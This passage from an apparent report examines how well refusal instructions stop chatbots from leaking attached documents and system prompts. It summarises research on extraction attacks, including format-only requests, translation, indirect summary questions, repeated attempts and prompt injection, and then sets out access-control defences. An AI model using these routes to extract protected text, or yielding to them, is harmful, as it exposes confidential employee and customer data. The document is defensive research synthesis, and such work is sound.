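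Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found much the same pattern in 13 models when they kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt, using eight kinds of instruction at three levels of clarity. All of them refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in readiness to refuse, after allowing for the other factors, but only 8% of the variation in *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Clearer instructions also produced more refusals without reliably improving this ability.

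The tests used harmful and harmless requests, not requests for documents, and the newest commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests each. If the result also holds for document requests, a personnel office that makes its chatbot's refusal instruction stricter will also make the chatbot refuse more of employees' ordinary questions about leave.

### Attention drift

Researchers can inspect open models to see how they handle the conflict between a refusal instruction and a request. As a model writes each token, it assigns weights, called attention, that control how much each earlier token in its context contributes to the new one.

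Yang and colleagues measured attention in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 refusal instructions and 200 requests for the system prompt, for 200,000 cases per model. For each case they computed the average attention on the refusal instruction and on the user's request, then divided the first average by the sum of the two. A ratio of 0.5 means that the instruction and the request got equal attention per token.

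The ratio tended to be lower when the model disclosed its system prompt than when it refused, and the difference was already present at the first token of the reply. The researchers call this "attention drift", a shift of weight from the refusal instruction to the user's request.

Researchers traced the disclosure through the steps of the model's calculation. The model first scores each earlier token by how well it matches what the model is about to write, and a request tends to match the reply it asks for. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights and exaggerates the differences between them. A token that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores three points higher gets about 20 times.

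The average differences in score were small. In the Mistral model, 8.7% of the request's tokens scored zero or above, with an average of 0.62, compared with 5.8% of the refusal instruction's tokens, with an average of 0.52. If every such token had the average score and the rest got no attention, the request would get only about 1.6 times as much attention per token as the refusal instruction. A few tokens with scores well above these averages probably account for much of the drift.

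#### Whether it is a cause

These measurements show an association between disclosure and low attention to the refusal instruction. The low attention might lead the model to disclose, but a model that is already going to comply might also attend more to the request. The second possibility is serious because the main figures come from the model's last layer, after most of the processing that shapes the reply.

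As a remedy, Yang and colleagues added a trained block of numbers after the refusal instruction to draw attention back to it, and the models disclosed much less. However, the training also rewarded the model for writing the refusal phrase when someone asked for the system prompt. That reward alone could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't settle whether attention had anything to do with it.

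An experiment that changes the weighting directly is better evidence. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, gave three open models conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that required English and a user who asked for French. The models followed the system prompt in only 4% to 18% of cases. The researchers then found the parts of each model where the user's instruction influenced the first token more than the system prompt did. When they amplified the stored signal from the system prompt there and weakened the signal from the user, the models followed the system prompt in 70% to 92% of cases. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that demanded obedience never raised the figure above 32%.

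The method also worked in reverse. When a message contained one demand from a senior person and another from a junior one, the researchers shifted the weight towards the junior person. In simple cases, the rate at which the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, followed the senior person fell from 42.5% to 15.9%.

The weighting therefore helps decide which of two simple instructions an open model follows. This doesn't establish that the same process explains why commercial bots disclose documents. Strengthening the signal from an instruction may make a model follow it even if something other than the weighting originally led the model to follow the other one, and no one appears to have run this experiment with a knowledge base and a refusal instruction.

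### One aim, many wordings

A builder writes the refusal instruction before knowing what users will ask, so its success depends on the model recognising which new requests the instruction forbids.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model discloses its documents. In one LeakDojo test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the request to copy that accompanied the search questions, and the share of replies in which the model copied a document ranged from 39.5% to 100%. They also tried a second model that screened incoming requests. With one method, the screening cut the loss from 57.5% to 0.2% of the possible maximum, but requests reworded to look like an ordinary task got past it and brought the loss back to 59.6%.

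A case from late 2026 shows the same weakness in a company's own assistant. In *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), a tester at the French security company Quarkslab describes an authorised test of a customer's support chatbot before its release. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant in many different ways to say something about itself, and all of them failed.

The tester then tried requests that concerned only the form of the answer. The first failed too, but the next, attempt 131, made the assistant disclose internal material. Over more than 200 attempts, it revealed how its parts fitted together, which tools it used, its safety classifier's results, and procedures written for support staff, but never its system prompt.

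The assistant was good at refusing questions about itself. If the early attempts had succeeded 2.3% of the time on average, there would have been only a one-in-twenty chance of 129 failures in a row, so their true success rate was probably lower. But the assistant was much worse at noticing when an answer to a different kind of request would contain the same information.

El Yadini concludes that a rule in the system prompt guards against certain questions rather than certain answers, and recommends filtering the output. Many refusal instructions do restrict answers, because they forbid the bot to reveal particular material. But the model still has to connect the rule with the reply it is about to write, and a request about layout does little to prompt that connection.

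This is a single case, so it shows how the failure can happen but not how often it does. The published demonstration is a simplified copy for an invented health insurer, and it uses GPT-4.1 mini because Quarkslab didn't know which model its customer had used.

### Repeated tries

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a temperature of zero removes it.

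A model can disclose its documents even without randomness in its output. In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues ran one extraction method against the medical texts at five temperatures. At zero, the model copied text in 98% of its replies and the method recovered 56.5% of the possible maximum. At the four higher settings, the model copied text in 91.5% to 94% of its replies and the method recovered 39.4% to 49.7%. Lowering the temperature to make the bot more predictable would not have reduced disclosure in this test.

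Luck matters more when a request rarely works than when it nearly always does. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt when the model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%.

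If the attempts had been independent, ten would have been enough to reach 86%. The much slower rise means that the attack failed repeatedly in some cases and succeeded quickly in others. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed in all 200 attempts. The variation between replies is therefore the least important of the five premises, since it makes an existing weakness easier to exploit but doesn't create one.

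These figures are for hidden instructions, not for users who ask for files, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Repeated attempts should affect success in a similar way for file requests, but the success rates could be very different.

### The builder wants the text used

A password is easier to protect than a leave policy because the model never needs to mention the password. The staff-handbook bot has to use the leave policy in nearly every answer about leave. If an employee asks exactly what the policy says about unpaid leave, the most helpful and accurate reply is a quotation.

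In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues compared how much the bots leaked with how faithful their ordinary answers were, meaning how far the retrieved text supported the claims. On three collections, more faithful setups tended to leak more. That makes sense, because a model that sticks closely to its source when it answers can more easily repeat that source on request.

The summarising model may account for some of the pattern, because it lowered both leakage and faithfulness in the setups that used it. The trade-off also doesn't always hold, since adding software that improved the order of the search results barely changed how much leaked.

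Still, the finding matters to builders because faithfulness is one of the main reasons to attach documents. If a personnel office switches to a more faithful bot so that employees stop getting invented rules about leave, the notes on disciplinary cases may become easier to extract.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can partly answer this argument by training a model to put the builder's instructions ahead of the user's requests. Researchers call such a ranking an instruction hierarchy. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers proposed training models to follow one. The company now ranks its own rules first (system), followed by the builder's guidance (developer), the user's requests (user), and material returned by tools (tool).

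*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule for handling instructions of different rank. If a reply can satisfy both the higher-ranking instructions and the next one down, the model must choose such a reply. Otherwise, it must ignore the lower-ranking instruction and give a reply that the higher-ranking ones allow. If the personnel office has forbidden the bot to list its files and an employee asks for a list, no reply satisfies both, so the bot must follow the personnel office's instruction.

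The OpenAI team taught this rule to GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Each task had a simple high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checked whether the reply obeyed it. A second model wrote messages that conflicted with the instruction and revised them until they were hard to resist. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model lost its reward if it refused them.

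#### How much the training helped

Across 16 benchmarks, the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1%. The team also hired 127 people to attack the models and paid bonuses for success, usually from a pool of $510 for each combination of model and type of task. The attackers could change their approach after every reply.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Tasks on which an attacker succeeded |
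|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 32.8 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After the training | 52.4 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After the training, with a second check on replies | 43.1 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

The training cut the attackers' success by about two-thirds, even though they tried harder. Most employees who use a staff-handbook bot have less skill and patience than these attackers and no bonus, so the risk from any one of them should be lower. But determined attackers still succeeded on about one task in nine. If each of 52 attempts per task had an independent 0.4% chance of working, they would have succeeded on about 19% of tasks. The actual rate was lower, so the successes were probably concentrated on certain tasks or among certain attackers.

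The training had modest drawbacks. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. It became little more likely to refuse harmless requests, but only because some training tasks penalized such refusals. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, the average score for handling harmless requests properly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, while obedience to the higher-ranking instruction rose slightly.

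#### Other ways to teach the ranking

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier approach that trains a model to reason about how the user's message relates to the system prompt before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages in the training data to conflict with the system prompt. The model being trained had to reject the conflicting part and still help with the rest. The OpenAI team argues that this training is more likely to cause needless refusals and uses weaker attacks, because the conflicting messages are fixed in advance.

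Bolliger and Jäger trained an open model with eight billion parameters to respect five levels of authority, which can conflict in ten possible pairs. Their training requires a stronger preference for the right answer when the violation is more serious. The required margin is 0.3 × (how many levels apart the two instructions are) × (the number of levels below the one that should win). The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when a tool's output overrides the platform's rules, and 0.3 × 2 × 3 = 1.8 when a user overrides the builder. Compared with the standard method, which treats all violations alike, this improved average obedience across the ten pairs and halved the rate of needless refusals.

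They also attached a signal to every token showing which level it came from, which directly addresses the complaint that models treat all text alike. But the signal mainly affected how readily the model refused, and did less to improve its accuracy in resolving conflicts. The signal identifies where a sentence came from, but not whether the user's request conflicts with it.

#### What the training leaves standing

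A model may disclose its documents because it weighs the instruction to refuse against the user's request. Training the model to rank instructions by priority addresses this cause more than any other. The instruction to refuse is still text, but after the training it carries far more weight. Each attempt to get the documents is then less likely to succeed, which also makes repeated attempts less rewarding.

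The training helps less against new wordings. The improved model resisted many attacks that were not in its training, including some written by people, so it had learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But when Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate started low and rose gradually during training. A separate check on the replies slowed that rise. A ranking that withstands current requests may therefore fail against an attacker who can keep practising.

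An instruction to refuse does not stop the model from reading the protected text. An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions but does not control which users may know which facts. Giving tool output the lowest priority tells the model not to obey commands hidden in a retrieved document, but the model can still tell a user what the document contains.

It is harder to judge whether the builder's wish for helpful answers leads a model to disclose. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses as its main example a maths tutor whose developer has told it to help without giving away the answer. In a related test, the tutor's instructions contained the answer, and the trained model kept it secret in 99% of cases, up from 96% or 97%. The test allowed hints, so a model can use a secret to help someone without revealing it.

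That is encouraging, but a tutor has one short answer to protect and can give useful help without revealing it. The staff-handbook bot has 1,000 chunks, and for many questions the protected text is the answer. OpenAI's programs can easily check whether a reply contains a PIN, but a program to check whether a reply about a disciplinary case reveals too much is much harder to write. No published test seems to show how models with this training handle attached documents. The newest test of custom GPTs' files was published three months before OpenAI described the training method.

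OpenAI attributes several kinds of failure, including the disclosure of private information, to a model following the wrong instruction. This can explain why a model gives the file list to an employee who demands it. But when an employee asks in good faith how the company has dealt with lateness in the past, the question doesn't clearly conflict with an instruction to keep the files secret. A model that ranks its instructions perfectly may therefore still answer from the notes on disciplinary cases.

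## How well refusal instructions do in tests

In the download test by Shen and colleagues, builders' refusal instructions prevented downloads of the original files from six of the 296 custom GPTs with the code tool. Text from those files could still leak through OpenAI's background messages.

The researchers don't report how many of the 284 bots that released their files had also been told to refuse, so six out of 296 is not the success rate of refusal instructions. They did test three of the successful instructions in new bots.

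### The same instruction in different bots

The first instruction is a long set of security rules about confidential files. Another makes the bot give a fixed apology when someone asks it to list its files or explain how it works. The last is three sentences long and forbids downloading or copying files.

Shen and colleagues tested each instruction alone and with each of three system prompts from a public collection, including one for a web developer and one for a bot that asks users Socratic questions. This made 12 bots, each with the same four files of invented stories. The table shows the share of files the researchers could download.

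| System prompt | Security rules | Fixed apology | Download ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Web developer | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Socrates | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The security rules worked only when used on their own, and the fixed apology worked only with one of the system prompts. Both had protected files in the bots they came from, so a builder can't assume that an instruction copied from a secure bot will work in another.

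The download ban protected all but one of 16 files. Shen and colleagues attribute this to its clear and explicit wording. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the security rules also prohibit files from being "made available for download", and those rules failed with every system prompt.

The download ban also limited the bot to questions about Magento, software for running online shops. A request for a copy of a file is off topic for such a bot, so the model may have been more likely to refuse it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this explanation with data from a public game in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Against GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels when the bot was a general assistant, but 1.37 when it was supposed to talk only about wizards.

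If the topic limit was what prevented disclosure, it may also have made the bots much less useful. For example, a Socrates bot that discusses only online shops can't discuss philosophy. Shen and colleagues don't report whether their 12 bots still answered ordinary questions.

The test is also very small. In 11 of the 12 bots, all four files had the same outcome, so the results are closer to 12 observations than to 48. An instruction that held in only half of all bots would still have a 31% chance of failing in at most one of four bots. The download ban is promising, but four bots are too few to establish that it is reliable. The researchers tested only downloads, so the zeros in the table don't show that the bots would have refused to discuss or quote the files.

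### Fixed requests and persistent experts

Wu and colleagues also report a success. They rebuilt some of the leading GPTs from leaked system prompts, added protective wording, and found it effective against the requests that had worked on the originals. This is useful evidence about people who copy a known request from the internet. But those requests were chosen before the defence existed, so they are an easier test than someone who reads a refusal and tries another approach.

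Yu and colleagues tested refusal instructions in 2023. They set up two custom GPTs with a protected file and an instruction to refuse downloads, and turned on the code tool in one. Four of the researchers, all experienced at getting around models' instructions, had ten tries at each bot. They knew the file's name and whether the tool was on.

All four experts got the file from both chatbots. They needed 4, 1, 8 and 6 tries with the chatbot that lacked the code tool, and 3, 1, 4 and 5 with the one that had it.

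The refusal instruction probably slowed the experts down. In the same study's survey of public bots, every bot with files released something within three tries. With the refusal instruction, only three of the experts' eight attempts would have succeeded within that limit. The comparison is rough, because the experts wrote their own requests and the protected bots were not a sample of public ones. Still, an employee with a passing interest in the notes on disciplinary cases would probably give up before the eighth try.

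The experts had more trouble extracting system prompts than files. When the code tool was off, three of the four failed to get the bot's system prompt in ten tries. The protected file was a copy of the system prompt for OpenAI's DALL·E image bot, so the kind of text doesn't explain the difference. The two refusal instructions were similar but not identical, and four people are too few to measure the gap. Still, builders can't assume that a bot that protects its system prompt will also protect its files.

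### Why 52% is not a failure rate

In the study by Yang and colleagues, about 52% of the applications that leaked their system prompts had instructions not to. This figure alone doesn't show how often refusal instructions fail, because measuring their effect also requires knowing how many of the applications that didn't leak had such instructions.

Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked and 136 did not. About 553 of those that leaked had refusal instructions, and 511 did not. The effect of the instructions depends on the other 136:

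| Share of the 136 with refusal instructions | Leak rate with instructions | Leak rate without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| All | 80% | 100% |

The 52% figure could therefore occur whether the instructions help, do nothing or make disclosure more likely. Outside researchers can't easily find the missing share because they can read an application's instructions only after it has leaked them.

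Even if all 136 secure applications had a refusal instruction, about 80% of the applications with such instructions still leaked. The tests applied heavy pressure and targeted system prompts rather than files.

### Protection and usefulness

Yang and colleagues then compared seven published defences on the three small open models they also used to study attention drift. Their benchmark has 50 system prompts, 200 requests per model for the system prompt, and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model scored how much of the system prompt leaked under each defence and how good the ordinary answers were, both from 1 to 10.

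Four of the seven defences change the wording of the system prompt. The others check replies for leaked text or replace the written prompt with trained numbers, which guide the model but which it can't output as text. In a follow-up with the same set-up, the researchers tested a plain refusal instruction, alone and followed by their own trained block of numbers, a method they call AREA. The ranges below give the lowest and highest scores across the models.

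| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal instruction | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 |
| Four other changes of wording | 5.3–7.1 | 6.0–7.6 |
| PromptKeeper (checks replies) | 2.5–5.9 | 4.0–5.6 |
| PromptObfuscation (replaces the prompt) | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 |
| SysVec (replaces the prompt) | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 |
| AREA | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 |

None of the seven defences combined low leakage with good answers. Changes to the wording kept the answers good but still leaked much of the system prompt. Replacing the prompt with trained numbers almost stopped the leaks, but the numbers didn't capture everything the written prompt had told the model to do. PromptKeeper often mistook normal answers for leaks because good answers to open-ended questions vary so much.

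AREA did better on both measures together, but it needs access to the model's internals, so only the platform can use it, not a builder. It also has to be trained separately for each system prompt, which took about nine minutes per prompt on one high-end chip.

The comparison has no result for a model without any defence, so it doesn't show how much leakage the plain refusal instruction prevented. The models are also much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, which may follow a refusal instruction more reliably.

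### A secret code in 363 models

The newest evidence suggests that some of them do. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, November 2026) reports a test of 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each model had a random 16-character code in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

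The agent got the code at least once from 296 of the 346 suitable models (86%) and failed with the other 50. Another 17 models were unsuitable, for instance because they produced only audio.

Many of the 50 models that resisted were recent ones from large American companies. About half were from OpenAI, including every tested GPT model from version 5.5 onwards. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 also resisted, while every earlier Opus model in the test revealed the code. Google's Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6 and 4.7 resisted too, though Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5 did not.

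Newer models were not always better at resisting. The original GPT-5 resisted, but GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did not. The study can't explain why, since it didn't examine how the companies had trained their models.

Near the end, the researcher steered the agent through about 2,700 further conversations with the most resistant models, and only one more model disclosed its code. This is much stronger evidence of resistance than a single refusal, though it can't rule out that another request would have worked.

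The 296 successes don't show how often each model discloses a secret, because the agent moved on as soon as a model had revealed the code once. Some of these models may disclose a secret at almost every request, and others only rarely. Partial leaks did not count, so Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is among the 50 models not counted as successes, even though it disclosed something in one attempt.

The results for hosted bots are encouraging when the demands are blunt. Most published rates for custom GPTs come from older models, so they probably overstate how often the newest OpenAI models would comply with the same requests. However, a random code is easier to keep secret than a leave policy that the bot has to use in its answers.

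### Four kinds of failure

Builders need more than a single leak rate to judge a refusal instruction, because a bot can refuse a request and still disclose the same material in another way, or refuse so readily that it stops being useful.

#### Refusing one wording and answering another

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Security!*, gave models meeting transcripts and told them not to disclose a particular topic. They then asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about the forbidden topics in several ways. It leaked 3% of the time when openly asked to disclose unreleased information, but 56% of the time when asked what the group or committee had discussed.

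Both rates are multiples of 1/32 (3.13% and 56.25% before rounding), so each wording was probably tried on only 32 questions. Even so, the difference between 1 leak and 18 is too large to be chance. The instruction and the protected topics stayed the same, but the second wording sounded like ordinary office business.

Listing forbidden forms of disclosure in the instruction doesn't reliably prevent them. The system prompt in the test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues explicitly prohibited revealing the code through translation. Yet 170 of the agent's 300 successes, including those on four models released later, involved a language other than English. The agent tried such a request first on every model, so the count doesn't show that other languages work better than English.

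#### Refusing to quote and then summarising

In their main test, Chang and colleagues compared how ten models handled direct questions about details of the forbidden topic and indirect questions about a wider discussion that included it. The indirect questions required the model to describe the permitted parts of the discussion and leave out the rest.

| Model | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
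|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.4% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.1% | 64.3% |
| Average of all ten models | 8.1% | 47.1% |

The gap is not due to chance, since there were 2,092 questions of each kind. It is the most worrying result for hosted bots, because an honest user might ask the indirect questions. An employee who wants an overview of how the company handles lateness isn't trying to get around the refusal instructions, but a good overview may draw on the notes on disciplinary cases.

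Chang and colleagues also had two models answer and then revise their answers to obey the rule. Leaks fell from 49% to 44% for GPT-4o mini and from 51% to 41% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models corrected some of their mistakes but missed most.

A strong defence against quotation can still allow paraphrase. Yang and colleagues let an attacker refine its requests over 90 rounds, always keeping those whose replies came closest to the hidden system prompt. Models defended with AREA rarely repeated the prompt word for word, but they increasingly paraphrased it. No real attacker has such perfect feedback, so this is a worst case.

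#### Confirming that a file exists

In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model is told not to disclose a designer's concerns about a new remote control. When asked about them, it answers that it can't give details because it must not disclose any information about those concerns. The benchmark counts this as a success because the model kept the details secret, even though the answer confirmed that the designer had concerns.

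Confirming that a secret exists is sometimes harmless, as in the password game, where every player already knows there is a password. But if an employee asks the staff-handbook bot about a file on redundancies and it replies that the file is confidential, the employee learns that redundancies are being considered, which is the most important fact in the file.

A standard refusal hides whether a file exists only if the bot always gives the same reply about a confidential file as about one that was never attached. A model trained to be helpful tends to explain its refusal, and the explanation reveals that the file exists.

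#### Refusing legitimate questions

A leak rate means little without a measure of how well the bot still serves its users, because a bot that refuses everything leaks nothing. Pfister and colleagues sent their protected chatbots 1,000 everyday requests and 60 harmless ones written to resemble attempts to get the password. With most of the defences, the bots completed very different shares of the two sets.

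A builder who tests a new refusal instruction with only a few easy questions may therefore miss the damage. The personnel office should ask its bot how much leave a new father gets, but also how much notice a manager must give before a disciplinary meeting. The second question is legitimate, but its subject is close to that of the forbidden notes.

Refusal instructions can also make a bot's answers worse even when it doesn't refuse. Pfister and colleagues compared a chatbot with no instruction to protect its password, one with a single-sentence instruction, and one with a long set of rules. The long rules made answers to harmless requests noticeably shorter and changed their content. The single sentence had a smaller effect. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, so this is only indirect evidence of lower quality.

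### Stopping casual requests

Refusal instructions work best against people who ask once, in obvious words, and accept the answer. In the meeting test, GPT-4o leaked on only 1.8% of the direct questions and o4-mini on none, and the newest commercial models appear more resistant to persuasion. Most users of a staff-handbook bot probably behave this way. An instruction is easy to write and will prevent many awkward conversations for the personnel office.

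Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single leak would do. If 500 employees each asked the bot one direct question about a confidential file, a 1.8% leak rate would mean about nine disclosures, and any of those nine employees could forward what they had learned. That may be tolerable for a draft style guide that the office would rather not circulate, but not for the notes on disciplinary cases. A persistent colleague, or one who innocently asks for an overview, might get those notes despite the instruction.

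Given the results with the download ban and the single sentence, a short, specific instruction is a better start for the style guide than a page of rules. The builder needs to test it in the finished bot with both ordinary questions and requests for the file, and again whenever the system prompt or the model changes.

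## Controls that do not depend on the model refusing

A refusal instruction may be enough for a draft style guide, but notes on disciplinary cases need protection that works even if the model would disclose them. That protection comes from deciding who may read a text before the model receives it.

A model that refuses to disclose a document still has its text. Access control uses separate software to check who is asking, and gives the model the text only if that person is allowed to see it.

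### The same salary question from two people

The personnel office wants to let managers look up their own staff's pay in the salary spreadsheet. Priya's manager and an employee who started on Monday both ask the staff-handbook bot what Priya earns.

With a refusal instruction, the system prompt tells the model to give salaries only to managers. The search retrieves Priya's salary for both the new employee and the manager, and the model has to infer who is a manager from what each has typed. The new employee can claim to be Priya's manager, while the real manager may get a refusal because she didn't mention her job. The office could have the software add each user's verified name and job to the context. That would identify who was asking, but the salary would still be in the context when the new employee asked.

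If the office uses access control, both people sign in with their company accounts. The software looks them up in the staff directory and includes Priya's salary only in the manager's search. The manager learns that Priya earns £47,000. The bot tells the new employee that it has no such information, which is true. Rewording or repeating the question will not get the new employee the salary. The model might invent a figure, but that would be a mistake rather than a leak.

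Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the privacy risks of RAG. A custom GPT has this risk by design because it answers every user from all the files its builder attached.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises builders not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Passwords don't belong in it, and the model must not decide who has permission to do what. OWASP wants those decisions left to software that gives the same result every time and can be audited.

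The 2026 edition of OWASP's list extends this advice to "hidden context", meaning anything the model receives that users aren't supposed to see. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, developers should assume that users can discover hidden context and should never make it the only control on permissions. SecureFlag, which trains software developers in security, counts text retrieved from a knowledge base as hidden context. A refusal instruction can therefore be extra protection, but not the only protection. When OWASP (2026) announced the new edition, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, recommended "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access.

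### Leaving the document out

The strongest control is not to attach the document. If the notes on disciplinary cases are not in the knowledge base, the bot can't disclose them through its search, its code tool or a fault in the platform. The drawback is that managers have to look for the notes somewhere else. When only a few people need a document, a shared folder with ordinary permissions is usually good enough.

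This control misses copies of the same information. The guide to pay grades may use real salaries as examples, or someone may have pasted part of a disciplinary case into the system prompt. The office needs to search the remaining files for the same names and figures. For each file, it can ask whether it would be willing to email that file to everyone who can open the bot.

### Removing or replacing sensitive passages

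Often only part of a document is sensitive. The office attached the salary spreadsheet so that employees could ask for the average salary in their grade. The chatbot could answer that from a table of averages, which wouldn't include anyone's individual pay. The table needs to leave out grades with very few employees, because their averages could reveal individual salaries.

Ordinary prose is harder to clean. Software can find and mask email addresses and phone numbers, but a description can identify a person without either. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who mentions chemotherapy at a named hospital. The message doesn't name the patient, but it reveals a serious illness and where the person is getting treatment. Deleting every name, place and organisation would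 protect people better but leave almost nothing useful.

Their alternative, called SAGE, replaces each document with a synthetic one. A language model first identifies the important kinds of information in the collection, extracts them from each document and writes a new document around them. Another model compares the new version with the original and reports anything that could identify a person. A third model rewrites the document until the reviewing model finds no more problems. The builder runs this process once, before the bot opens to users, and the model that answers questions receives only the synthetic versions.

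The researchers tested SAGE on medical conversations and on Wikipedia text into which they had mixed personal details from the Enron emails. They sent 250 requests for personal information to a bot using GPT-3.5, with these results:

| Version of the documents | Wikipedia mix: personal details disclosed | Wikipedia mix: requests that produced copied text | Medical: personal details disclosed | Medical: requests that produced copied text |
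|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 167 | 64 | 75 | 132 |
| Simple paraphrase | 28 | 9 | 42 | 81 |
| Synthetic, before the privacy review | 3 | 19 | 12 | 36 |
| Synthetic, after the privacy review | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Paraphrasing alone left more than half of the medical details exposed, so having a model reword patients' records isn't enough to protect them. The privacy review removed the details that remained in the synthetic versions. Zero disclosures in 250 requests is a strong result, but a true rate of about 1% could also produce it.

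The evidence that synthetic documents remain useful is weaker. In the medical test, answers based on them scored 0.094 out of 1 for word overlap with doctors' real answers, compared with 0.079 for answers based on the originals. But the model scored 0.077 with no documents. The originals barely helped, so this test can't show whether the synthetic versions kept what was useful in them.

The Wikipedia test is more informative because the original documents roughly doubled the model's scores on four sets of general-knowledge questions. Replacing them with synthetic documents raised the scores by 2% and 10% on two of the sets and lowered them by 9% and 17% on the other two. Some useful information was probably lost, but most of the benefit remained.

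Qi, Sahu and colleagues estimated the cost and time needed to rewrite collections of different sizes with SAGE. Their estimates were $1.60 and about two hours for 1,300 entries about Pokémon, and $6,097 and more than ten days for 517,000 Enron emails. They consider this impractical for large collections, but a company with half a million confidential emails might find $6,097 cheap. At the same rates per document, rewriting the 1,000 chunks of the staff handbook would cost about $1 to $12. Paying someone to check the new versions for accuracy would cost far more.

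Synthetic documents still disclose whatever facts they keep. A synthetic leave policy is useless unless it includes the fact that fathers get three weeks. The method suits the notes on disciplinary cases much better, because managers need to know how a case proceeds but rarely whose case it was.

When managers need to look up a case by the employee's name, the office can't remove the names before the software builds the search index. Bodea and colleagues point out that such systems have to protect personal information after retrieval, once the search has used it.

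### Checking permissions before retrieval

When the software cuts a file into chunks, it can label each chunk with the groups of people who may read that file. When someone asks a question, the software identifies the user and searches only the chunks labeled with one of that user's groups. If the notes on disciplinary cases fill 50 of the 1,000 chunks, the software searches only the other 950 for the new employee, so coverage of the notes stays at zero even after 10,000 questions.

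OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends this kind of search, with access-control labels and strict separation between groups of users. The index needs the same protection as the files, because attackers can reconstruct much of a text from its embeddings.

Software can check permissions before or after the search. Pinecone's *RAG with Access Control* covers both options, though Pinecone sells a database for storing embeddings and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Suppose an employee asks the handbook bot about lateness, and three of the four closest chunks come from the disciplinary notes. If the software checks permissions after the search, it discards those three and the model has to answer from one chunk. If it checks first, the model gets the four best chunks that the employee may read. But checking first can be slow in a company with millions of documents,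 because the software must identify everything the user may read before it can search. Either way, the notes stay secret as long as the check comes before the model receives the chunks.

Permissions also need to be detailed enough for the data. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes rules that apply to whole documents. Such rules work for the disciplinary notes, which every manager may read, but not for the salary spreadsheet, because each manager may see only some of the rows. The office would do better to keep salaries in a database that the bot searches with the permissions of the person asking.

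Permission checks can't correct a wrong or outdated label. If someone copies a paragraph from the disciplinary notes into the general handbook, the software treats it as part of the handbook and shows it to everyone. Deleted files can also be exposed, because a search index holds its own copy of the text. Tran and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that had supposedly been deleted.

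The main drawback is that someone has to label the files and update the permissions when people change jobs. The bot also has to identify its users. A museum's public chatbot can't distinguish one anonymous visitor from another, so the museum can attach only what every visitor may read.

### Turning off the code tool

In the download test by Shen and colleagues, only GPTs with the code tool released original files. Turning the tool off, which takes a builder one setting, therefore closed that route completely. The bot can still quote or summarise the files in the chat, and the platform may send their text to the browser in the background.

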